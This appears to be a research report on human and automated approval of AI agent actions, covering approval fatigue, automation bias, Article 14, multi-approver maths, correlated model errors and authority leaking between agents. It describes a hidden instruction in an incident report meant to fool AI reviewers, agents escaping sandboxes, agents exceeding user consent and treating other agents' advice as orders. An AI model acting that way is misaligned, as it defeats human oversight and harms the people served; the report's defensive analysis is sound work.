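Imprecise approvals tend to be read as covering more than the person agreed to. Anthropic tested its automated check on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and the check let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly counted something else as consent, a mistake that a tired person could easily make too. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

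### How carefully do people read requests?

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) expects users to face thousands of requests as agents spread and to start approving them by reflex.

Claude Code's users may already approve requests without checking them carefully. They accepted 93% of permission requests when Anthropic introduced the automated check, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a rate of 97%. These rates do not prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only one in 100 was harmful. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them, which suggests that they pay more attention to some questions than others, although the figures are not directly comparable because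 people may also reject a plan when they prefer another method.

The same article describes an experiment that is better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. They refused the command only 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

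The published counts also show that the testers would have added little to the check. They caught six commands that it missed, so requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

Anthropic was testing its own product in an artificial environment where the testers had nothing to lose. A remote operator who knows the ambulance crew would probably read more carefully. But the low stakes don't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because they were also low at the start of the session.

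Fatigue also leads people to turn off permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. An organisation that requires approval for every action may therefore end up with less control than one that requires it for only a few.

### Do experts catch wrong advice?

Automation bias affects experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

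| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The researchers had made up the AI system and its errors, so the figures measure how radiologists respond to bad advice, not how often a real product would mislead them.

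Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course reduced the bias, only that a good deal remained.

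Some of these shared errors would happen even if the doctor had not seen the AI's suggestion, because a case that misleads an AI system may also mislead a doctor. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro measured this with 13 family physicians and 260 simulated consultations in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026). When the AI was wrong, the physicians' first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 55.8% of cases if they could see it and in 38.8% if they could not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

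The assistant also raised the share of consultations in which the physician listed the right diagnosis among up to three, from 62.3% to 74.6%. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant, and the unassisted physicians could not look anything up, which probably inflated the improvement. Still, an approver who sees an AI's advice may do better on average but worse when the advice is wrong, which is the situation approval mainly exists for.

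A warning on the advice itself may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, another preprint, reports a trial with 72 physicians, again with errors in three of six cases. One group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each recommendation, a score and a traffic light based on ratings from three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw the recommendations alone. The traffic light would be less useful if the other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, since it would then reassure the physician about a wrong answer.

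Most of this evidence comes from tests on paper or in simulators. Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinics.

### Does it help to send people fewer requests?

Suppose a reviewer receives 200 requests a day, two of them harmful. Adding a filter that clears the requests that look safe leaves the reviewer with 20 a day, but the filter wrongly clears one harmful request in ten. On average, 1.8 harmful requests a day still reach the reviewer and 0.2 go through unseen, or one every five days.

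The effect on safety depends on how many harmful requests the reviewer catches:

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing | 3 hours 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Missed per day if the reviewer catches all they see | 0 | 0.2 |
| Missed per day if the reviewer catches half either way | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Missed per day if the reviewer catches half of them without the filter and nine in ten with it | 1.0 | 0.4 |
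| Missed per day if the reviewer catches 5% without the filter and 17% with it | 1.9 | 1.7 |

The filter saves three hours a day in every case, but it improves safety only if the reviewer becomes more careful. To make up for the harmful requests the filter lets through, the share the reviewer catches must rise by more than a ninth, for example from 50% to about 56%. The last row uses the testers' rates from Anthropic's experiment, and nearly all the harm still gets through. The saved time would be better spent reviewing each of the 20 requests for ten minutes, which would take as long as reviewing the original 200.

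The filter makes things worse for a reviewer who was already careful. Anthropic concedes this about its own check and does not recommend it as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems. The emergency service would also gain little from such a filter, because its staff confirm only four calls on the night of the flood.

Grouping requests can also reduce the burden. In *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, Cui, Ding and Bi (2026) propose a model that predicts which actions a particular user would authorise, so that the user can approve them together. The model accounts for dependencies between actions. If placing an order requires access to a credit card, for example, the model can't rate the order as more likely to be approved than the card access.

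Predicting a person's answer from their past decisions could work well for shopping, where the right answer depends largely on the user's taste. But the remote operator's answer depends on tonight's water level, which past decisions do not reveal. Approving requests in a batch also makes it easier to overlook a bad one.

### What does Article 14 require?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

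- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state

A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

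These rules cover much of what an approver needs, including the power to refuse, but Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve an action before it happens. The exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, a provider might comply by supplying a screen for staff to monitor and a stop button, neither of which would help with an action that takes effect in a second and can't be undone.

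The duty on automation bias is also modest, since wrong advice lowered scores even among the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial. A provider that wants to do more than warn its users could limit the number of requests per shift, or add requests it knows are bad to test whether staff refuse them.

The AI Omnibus postponed Article 14 and the other duties for high-risk AI from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law. Until then, Article 14 does not require suppliers to provide for human oversight, so a hospital buying a triage system should ask the supplier how staff can oversee it.

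### Should approvers have to show that they understand?

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed a much more demanding kind of approval in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023). He suggested that AI systems should ask a human before any consequential action, such as a very large transaction or firing somebody. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, rather than just press "okay", so the AI might first have to teach them the background and then quiz them.

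A quiz would catch reviewers who approve by reflex. It is less likely to catch those the AI has misinformed, because the AI requesting approval also writes the lesson and marks the answers. Somebody else should supply at least some of the questions, such as "What would make you refuse?" In Schulman's version, the model also enforces the rule on itself. Enforcing it outside the model would be safer, because the rule would still hold if the model misjudged which actions were consequential.

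Schulman called his own idea deeply flawed. It would slow things down, so people would press to get rid of it. He was more worried that regulators would come under pressure to stop AI from doing work it should be allowed to do, and that much of the benefit of AI could be lost as a result. He compared this with New York's subway trains, which he said still have conductors because their union lobbied for them.

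The delay alone rules the method out for many decisions. If the lesson and quiz took five minutes per approval, the four approvals on the night of the flood would take 20 minutes instead of 80 seconds. The method suits decisions that people make in advance, such as which closed roads an ambulance may ever use.

### What if there is no time to ask?

When a decision can't wait, a person can approve limits beforehand, as regulators do for automated driving. Programmers set such limits with a sandbox, an enclosed environment where an agent can work freely but can't reach anything outside. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in internal use at the company. The sandbox restricts both the folders that Claude Code can change and the internet addresses it can reach. Both limits are needed, because an agent with free internet access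 could send out secret files, and one that could change any file might escape the sandbox and gain internet access.

Limits must also be narrow. South warns that authorising a flexible agent in advance conflicts with least privilege. The remote operator could reduce that conflict by approving three named roads until midnight, at walking pace, while the gauges read below 15 cm. The enforcement point can check each of those conditions without human input, but it could not check a vague one such as "when it seems safe".

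Other requests need an answer from a person who may not be there. AWS recommends a timeout, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. UT Austin adds that a system should never treat an operator's absence as agreement. Similarly, Claude Code's agent has to stop and ask the user if the automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If it is running with no user to ask, the program ends.

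If nobody answers an agent's request for permission, refusing the request by default is safe only when doing nothing is safe. Suppose an agent controls a pump that delivers a painkiller, and asks to raise the dose. If no clinician answers within two minutes, the pump should keep to the last approved dose, because stopping the pump would leave the patient in pain and raising the dose could stop their breathing. If the patient's breathing has already slowed, the safe default may be to stop the pump and sound an alarm. A clinician has to choose these defaults before anyone connects the pump, because nobody will be available to choose them when a request expires.

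Hospitals also need emergency exceptions to their access rules. A doctor may lack permission to open the record of an unconscious patient who has just arrived from another district. Under an emergency override, often called "break glass", the doctor gives a reason and gets access immediately, and somebody reviews the decision afterwards. UT Austin recommends stronger identity checks and more detailed logs for such overrides than for ordinary access.

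An override of this kind lets someone act without prior approval and holds them accountable afterwards. That is reasonable for reading a record, because a delay could kill the patient and a doctor who snoops can expect to be caught. It is much less suitable for an action that a later review can't put right, such as deleting the record.

The agent should not be able to use the emergency override itself. If it could, a false report of an emergency would be enough to widen its access. In the flood, a nurse could use the override to let the triage agent read the record of someone missing from the incident reports, for that patient only and for the next hour. The service would then have to review every override. If staff used it 40 times that night and each review took five minutes, the reviews would take more than three hours the next day. If most of the 40 were for the same good reason, the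 service should change the ordinary permission so that staff no longer need the override.

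## Does requiring several approvers make approval safer?

A second approver can catch what the first one missed, but only if the two don't tend to make the same mistakes. Requiring several people to agree, known as consensus approval, also slows decisions and gives more people the power to block a good action.

### Three ways to combine approvals

A unanimity rule requires everyone asked to agree. A set-number rule requires a set number of people in a group to agree, such as any two of three duty officers. A domain rule requires one approver from each area the action affects. For example, if an ambulance could reach a patient only by entering a closed road and crossing a military airfield, both the remote operator and an officer would have to agree.

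The best-known example of unanimity is the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. According to the US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), the rule is meant to prevent anyone acting alone from carrying out a wrong or unauthorised act on a weapon. At least two authorised people must be present during any task in a "no-lone zone". In American missile silos, two people must turn separate keys placed too far apart for one person to reach both in time, according to President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*.

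The rule also requires each member of the team to know the task's safety requirements, be able to detect a wrong act promptly, and take immediate steps to stop it. Two people with only interim certification may not form a team, and a guard who controls entry to a zone may not pair with somebody inside it. By the same standard, a nurse's signature on a request for a surveillance flight should not count as a second approval, because she could not tell a bad request from a good one.

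Businesses more often use separation of duties, which assigns the steps of a process to different people. One employee may enter an invoice, a second approve it and a third send the money, so nobody can pay a fake supplier alone. Similarly, the Air Force bars the people who store and account for tamper seals on nuclear equipment from installing them. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) applies the same idea to agents. An agent may start an operation such as permanently blocking a bank account, but the organisation keeps the authority to let the operation continue.

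Domain rules extend separation of duties, because each approver answers a different question. Designers can also combine the rules. *Quantifying Trust* (2026), which proposes financial safeguards for work by AI agents, requires two of three signatures for a release when an assistant agent acts for a person. The assistant must always sign, along with either the person or an underwriter who covers the risk. A release therefore needs more signatures than if the person approved it alone, but it can go ahead without the person's. A set-number rule needs to specify which approvers are mandatory.

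### Two people for one biometric match

According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 14*, the EU AI Act normally requires at least two people to separately verify and confirm a match from remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. Each person must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

If a camera in an evacuation centre matched a man's face with a photograph on a missing-persons list, two trained members of staff would have to check the match before anyone told the family. They would need to check it separately, because someone who has just seen a colleague say "yes" is more likely to agree.

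The AI Act's *Recital 73*, which explains the requirement, makes it easy to satisfy. Both people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator. Their checks should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and automatic entries in the system's log may be enough to record them. Two colleagues could therefore look at the same blurred photograph and make the same mistake.

The requirement also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A false match in those fields could lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exception may remove the second check where people need it most.

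### How much does a second reviewer catch?

Suppose each reviewer misses a harmful action one time in ten, independently of the others. If two reviewers must both approve, the chance that both miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If any two of three reviewers can approve, a harmful action goes ahead when exactly two miss it or all three do, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

Reviewers also refuse good actions by mistake. If each of two reviewers does so 5% of the time, both approve a good action with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so requiring both approvals blocks 9.75% of good actions.

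| Rule | Harmful actions that go ahead | Good actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 5% |
| Both of two | 1% | 9.75% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.1% | 14.3% |

On these figures, requiring approval from two of three reviewers lets through fewer harmful actions and blocks fewer good ones than relying on a single reviewer, although it takes up to three times as much work. Requiring unanimous approval lets through even fewer harmful actions but blocks many more good ones.

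Whether a second reviewer is worth adding depends on how common and how serious the harmful actions are. Suppose a service receives 200 requests a day, two of them harmful. Adding a second reviewer, if both had to approve, would stop one more harmful action every five or six days and wrongly refuse about nine more good ones every day. That is more than 50 extra refusals for each additional harmful action stopped. An armed force might accept this for missile launches, but an office would not accept it for emails.

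The table assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently. A correlation, r, measures how far they make them together. It is 0 if their mistakes are independent and 1 if they always miss the same actions. When each reviewer misses with probability p:

**Chance that both miss = p² + r × p(1 − p)**

If each reviewer's miss rate (p) is 0.1 and the correlation between their misses (r) is 0.5, the probability that both miss is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. Adding the second reviewer therefore cuts misses from 10% to 5.5%, rather than to the 1% shown in the table.

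Adding more reviewers may not help much. Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves 10% of harmful actions. In half of all cases the reviewers rely on the same water gauge and reach the same answer, and in the other half they judge independently, so any two reviewers' decisions have a correlation of 0.5. Even if three reviewers must all approve, a harmful action still goes ahead about 5% of the time, and requiring a hundred would not reduce the rate below 5%. Adding a second gauge would help more than adding a fourth reviewer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point as a design principle, that actions with more serious consequences need stronger authorisation with fewer shared ways of failing.

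### Do separate minds make separate mistakes?

Software engineers once hoped to make systems more reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the answer that most versions give. The expected benefit depends on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes Knight and Leveson's 1984 tests of that assumption.

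Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers ran all 27 on a million simulated cases and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

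Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But in 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed together. That is about ten times the number expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent, which is about 126. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

One university's teaching could not explain the shared mistakes, since all those in the researchers' preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Several programmers had gone wrong on the same difficult parts of the problem. For example, more than one forgot one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* adds that programs with seemingly unrelated faults also failed on the same inputs. Two approvers can likewise reason differently and still both be wrong about an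 unusual case.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of the method, blamed the result on a casual programming process. Knight and Leveson replied that his own experiments had not tested for independence. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities. That study used a development process much closer to his and still found that failures were not independent.

The researchers did not dismiss voting, which still made failures much rarer. A single version failed about 700 times in a million on average, while a vote among three failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed only about once in a million. The researchers acknowledged that the programs were short and that the result may not extend to other problems. But people made these mistakes, and there is little reason to think that approvers are immune to similar ones.

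An organisation can measure how often its approvers fail together if they fail often enough. The emergency service could plant 200 harmful requests among the real ones during training. With the figures used earlier, each reviewer would miss about 20. Both would miss about two requests if their mistakes were independent, and about 11 if the correlation were 0.5. Rare failures are much harder to study. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

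### Do language models make the same mistakes?

AI reviewers are cheap and fast, so an organisation may be tempted to replace a second human approver with a second model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how similar different models' mistakes are. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had each answered more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one-third by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

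Models from the same company tended to be more alike, and so did accurate models from different companies. Buying the two best models from rival suppliers may therefore give less protection than it seems to. The 60% figure can't be used as r in the formula above because it covers only the questions that both models got wrong. It doesn't measure how often both fail, and more accurate models have fewer mistakes to share.

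Kim, Garg and colleagues also had one model mark another's answers, which is close to the job of an AI approver. The marking model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A stronger model checking a weak agent from the same company would approve some of the agent's mistakes for the same reason.

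*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that shared mistakes limited the accuracy of a majority vote among 15 models. The vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was often wrong. If their mistakes were independent, 15 models that were each right only 80% of the time would produce a correct majority in more than 99% of cases. In the medical triage benchmark described earlier, voting added less than one percentage point.

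*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If those correlations applied to reviewers who each miss 10% of harmful actions, two model reviewers would together let through 7.9% of them, compared with 2.8% for two people with a correlation of 0.2. This comparison is rough because forecast errors vary in size, whereas an approval is either right or wrong. The human range also comes from other research, and the models are no longer the newest.

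On this evidence, a second model is a weak substitute for a second person. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda based on interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. They argue that multi-party authorisation, in which several parties must approve an action, works because reviewers know different things and make largely uncorrelated errors. Agents trained on similar data are likely to have the same blind spots, and the same malicious input may fool all of them.

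Malicious input is the most worrying case, because an attacker can look for inputs that make the reviewers fail together. For example, somebody might hide an instruction in an incident report telling any AI reader to treat the valley road as safe. Two AI reviewers might both obey it even if they rarely share ordinary mistakes, and the emergency service would not discover this by testing them on ordinary requests.

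Gekker and colleagues advise against using agents' reviews of one another as a primary safeguard. They prefer human review, limits built into hardware, or formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has a certain property). Some of them work for companies that sell AI security assessments or tools for monitoring agents, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could benefit those companies. However, the studies of shared errors also support the advice against relying on AI reviewers.

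A more optimistic proposal is to choose AI reviewers that fail in different ways. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a system that adds a reviewer to the panel only if the correlation between its failures and those of each reviewer already chosen is below a set limit. The limit becomes stricter as the risk rises, and reviewers in critical roles can veto an action. This is better than counting votes, but it requires reliable estimates of the correlations, including for attacks that nobody has tried yet.

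A person and a model are probably less likely to make the same mistake than two models are. To keep that advantage, the person should decide before seeing the model's answer, because people often follow wrong advice from an AI system.

### A scheme in which agents cannot ask

Even with human approvers, a designer has to decide whether an agent may start the approval process. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that does not allow agents to start it. The scheme governs more than 20 AI agents that help run network equipment in hundreds of data centres. All the paper's authors work at Microsoft.

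| Tier | Use | How long access lasts | What an agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Reading and diagnosis | Indefinitely | Read |
| Elevated | Changes to configuration | Up to eight hours | Act only through a playbook |
| Multi-party approval | Changes to live systems | One operation | Cannot start a request |

A playbook is a fixed sequence of steps that people have written, reviewed and tested in advance. An agent that finds a faulty router can pass the repair to a suitable playbook, but it can't change the router directly. If the repair needs multi-party approval, the agent can't begin the process.

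Malik and colleagues justify the ban by arguing that a system whose behaviour varies from one run to the next should never be able to authorise its own high-risk actions. That argument alone doesn't require the ban, because asking for approval is different from granting it. In the emergency service, the defence liaison agent may prepare a request for a flight, and an officer can still refuse it. But the ban also prevents an agent from wearing approvers down with repeated requests or writing a persuasive case for a bad one, and it ensures that a person looks at the problem before anyone else has to approve a solution.

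This rule causes delay. If the defence liaison agent worked under it, a dispatcher would have to notice that a flight was needed and write the request. On a night when all the dispatchers are on the telephone, that might not happen. The scheme's designers acknowledge a related weakness. An agent works with the authority of a particular person, who must be logged in, so it may be unable to handle an incident after hours.

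Over eight months, Malik and colleagues recorded no unauthorised changes and blocked all 47 detected attempts by agents or other users to gain extra privileges. The system wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. These results from a working system are encouraging, but the company was reporting on itself, and the count excludes any undetected attempts.

The results also include no separate figures for multi-party approval, such as how many requests approvers received or how many bad ones they stopped. Agents could not change the core platform or the network devices directly, and this restriction may explain the absence of unauthorised changes better than the judgement of several approvers does. The results therefore support keeping dangerous tools away from agents more strongly than they support multi-party approval.

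### What if the approvers disagree or don't answer?

Each extra approver is another person who may be asleep, busy or opposed. Suppose each one independently answers within five minutes 80% of the time. The chance that two named approvers both answer in time is 64%, and for three it is about 51%. If only two of the three need to answer, the chance rises to almost 90%.

Requiring a set number of approvals from a larger group protects well against deadlock, but only when the approvers are interchangeable, as when any two of three remote operators can judge a closed road. A rule that requires approval from each domain needs a deputy for every approver, because two doctors can't stand in for an absent officer.

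A system also needs a rule for split votes. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) proposes one with three outcomes. The system rejects an action if anyone with a veto rejects it or if rejections reach a set number. It approves the action if neither has happened and there are enough approvals. Any other result goes to a higher level. For example, if approval takes four of five votes and rejection takes three, somebody more senior would have to decide after a vote of three to two in favour with no veto.

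If no approver answers, *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* lets an organisation cancel the action or hold it. As with a single approver, the safer choice depends on the action.

The nuclear rules allow exceptions without giving up the main protection. Air Force personnel may depart from the two-person rule when an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security. But under the US Air Force's *Safety Rules for Long Term Storage and Maintenance Operations for Nuclear Weapons* (2024), no emergency justifies using a weapon without a valid, authenticated order. The emergency service could similarly let either approver alone call an ambulance back, but require both to send it across the airfield.

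### Does shared approval weaken responsibility?

When two people must approve an action, each may check it less carefully because they assume the other has checked it properly. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful actions when working alone, but 32% when working together. If their errors are independent, about 10% of harmful actions will still get past both, so the service would be paying two people for the same protection that one provided alone.

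The gain is even easier to lose when the reviewers' misses are correlated. If r is 0.5, the second reviewer's benefit disappears once each reviewer's miss rate rises from 10% to about 17%. That rise would be hard to notice from day to day, because most requests are harmless and both reviewers would still seem to be doing their jobs.

The Air Force deals with this by making each member of a team responsible for stopping a wrong act. The emergency service could go further and ask each approver a different question. One operator could confirm the water depth from a camera while another rings the ambulance crew about the patient's condition. Because each would do a separate check, an investigator could later tell who had missed what.

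### Who must consent when an action affects two domains?

An ambulance may have to cross a military airfield to avoid deep water. Only its remote operator can judge whether the road is passable, and only the airfield's officer knows whether an aircraft is about to land, so both must agree to the crossing. If the new route would add 20 minutes to a badly injured patient's journey, a clinician should agree as well.

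A domain rule makes sure that somebody with the right knowledge and authority considers each kind of harm, but each domain may still depend on one fallible person. If the operator misses 10% of dangers on the road, the officer's approval does not reduce that figure. The calculation that turned 10% into 1% applies only when two people can detect the same danger.

The service could have two approvers in each of the three domains, but if each of the six independently refused 5% of good requests, more than a quarter of good requests would fail. It is more sensible to require a second approver only where a mistake would do the most harm, which is probably the airfield.

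Somebody also has to decide which domains an action affects. Surapani and colleagues want the owner to give fresh approval for high-consequence actions such as payments, deletions and changes to permissions. In the Microsoft scheme, each team that owns a tool writes the rules for using it, within platform-wide limits that no team can override. The team responsible for a system usually knows best what could go wrong with it. After the company adopted this arrangement, the median time to change a rule fell from 5.3 days to 0.8. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement relies on every team having enough security expertise.

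Under this model, the hospital would set the approval rules for patient records, the road authority for closed roads and the armed forces for the airfield. The coordinator's developer could add approvers but not remove any. This still leaves out people and organisations that are affected but own none of the systems involved, such as a second hospital that will receive the patient, so the service would have to name someone to represent them.

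The rule also fails if a request doesn't mention one of its effects. If the vehicle agent asks only for "the shortest dry route" and the route planner picks one that crosses the airfield, the system may treat the request as a road matter and never contact the officer.

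## How does authority leak when one function calls another?

Authority often leaks through a call from one program to another. The second program uses authority that the first lacks and that the authority's owner never meant to lend. For example, a route planner may send an ambulance across an airfield without breaking any of its own rules, even though nobody has asked the airfield's officer.

### The compiler that erased the bills

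The standard example comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which draws on events about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in the same directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files there.

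Users could also have the compiler write debugging notes to a file they named. One user named Tymshare's billing file, which was in SYSX too. The user wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, so the operating system let it write the notes over the billing records.

Hardy could not blame the code that wrote the notes, because that code had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler could not refuse to write in other people's directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It could not refuse every file in SYSX either, since some users had legitimate access to that directory. Banning only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed.

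The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and no way to specify which to use for a given file. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between them, but some programs soon needed more than two sources. Meanwhile, the rule for opening a file had grown to fourteen "ands" and "ors". Each new permission created security problems in previously secure programs, and each new restriction broke working programs.

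Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a condition for the same fault in agents:

**Confused deputy = the user may not access a resource, the agent may, and the agent accesses it for the user**

In one example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The employee isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent can, because it also does administrative work there. The employee has logged in properly, so an identity check alone would not stop the request.

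Taken literally, the condition also covers harmless work. Tymshare's users weren't allowed to write to the statistics file, but the compiler did so when they ran it, as Tymshare intended. Similarly, a dispatcher who can't open patient records may still receive a ranking from a triage agent that has read them. The harmful case differs in who controls the access, because a user chose the billing file, whereas Tymshare chose the statistics file.

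### A limit lost in a hand-off

Agents often pass tasks to one another in ordinary sentences, and a summary can omit a limit. In an invented example, a doctor asks the coordinator to find out whether Ward 6 has a free bed for a patient, but not to book it. The coordinator writes "Bed needed on Ward 6" to a second agent, which has permission to book beds and books one. The booking system accepts the request because the login is valid and the bed is free. It cannot apply the doctor's limit because the coordinator's message left it out.

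Surapani and colleagues explain that the last system in the chain is unlikely to notice leaked authority, because the login it receives may identify the software that made the call but not the person who set the task. The login may also allow more than the task requires. An agent that only summarises documents should not inherit permission to change them, but it will if it uses the same login as a calling agent that has that permission.

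Leaving a detail out of a request can do as much harm as leaving out a limit. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a contractor who asks an office assistant for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The assistant passes on an accurate request that leaves out the departure airport and the class of ticket. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

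Reid and colleagues also cite a study in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from poor coordination, such as withholding information or failing to ask for clarification. The study counted failures in general, so it does not measure how often authority leaks. But an agent that guesses a missing detail, such as an airport, instead of asking for it may also assume that it has permission.

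### Advice taken as an order

A language model receives both recommendations and instructions as text. Suppose an agent without permission to take an action recommends it to a second agent that has permission. If the second agent treats the recommendation as an instruction, it uses its own authority to carry out the first agent's opinion. Reid and colleagues warn that agents tend to assume requests from other agents are already authorised, partly because developers do not generally train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

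It is hard to write a general rule for where advice ends. Siu and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to order the ingredients for a recipe on a website. The website may properly determine which ingredients the agent buys. But they call it a violation if the website also specifies which of the user's payment cards to use, since only the user may choose the card.

Their formal test would still allow the payment, because it accepts an instruction from an outside source whenever the resulting action serves the user's goal, and paying for the ingredients does. A workable rule has to list which decisions each source may determine. In the emergency service, the vehicle agent may use a confirmed ranking to decide which patient to consider first, but not to decide which roads the ambulance may use.

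### Facts that are harmless only when apart

Somebody may be entitled to know each of several facts but not what those facts reveal together. Database researchers have long studied this problem, which they call inference. Suppose a hospital publishes only totals, reporting that seven people in a valley take a certain psychiatric drug and that six of them are under 80. If the valley has only one resident aged 80 or over, her neighbours can work out that she takes the drug.

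Agents make such inferences more likely because people use them to combine sources. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant with access to a calendar, locations, emails and contacts. The assistant may discover a relationship that no single source reveals. A rule for each tool cannot prevent this, because every look-up is permitted. Writing a rule for each combination would soon become unmanageable, since ten sources can be combined in 1,013 ways.

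Databases can limit inference by checking the history of queries or adding small random errors to the totals they return. These methods cannot be applied directly to agents, which draw on many changing sources and combine them in ordinary language. Surapani and colleagues consider limiting combined information one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

Permitted actions can also be harmful in combination, as Oktenli warned about military decisions. For example, an agent could disclose a confidential file by reading it and then emailing its contents. In *From Thinker to Society*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call such sequences "unsafe action chains".

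Information can also move between people when one agent serves several of them. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which models summarised meetings between several parties and leaked private information at a rate of roughly 40%, even with explicit instructions to protect it. Developers train most models to talk to one user at a time, so a model has no reliable way to track who may know what.

### Approvals that outlast their conditions

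An approval depends on circumstances, but the digital pass that carries it usually expires at a set time. If the vehicle agent receives a one-hour pass for a closed road and the ambulance delivers its patient after 25 minutes, the pass stays valid for 35 minutes longer than needed. A 20-minute pass would have expired before the ambulance arrived.

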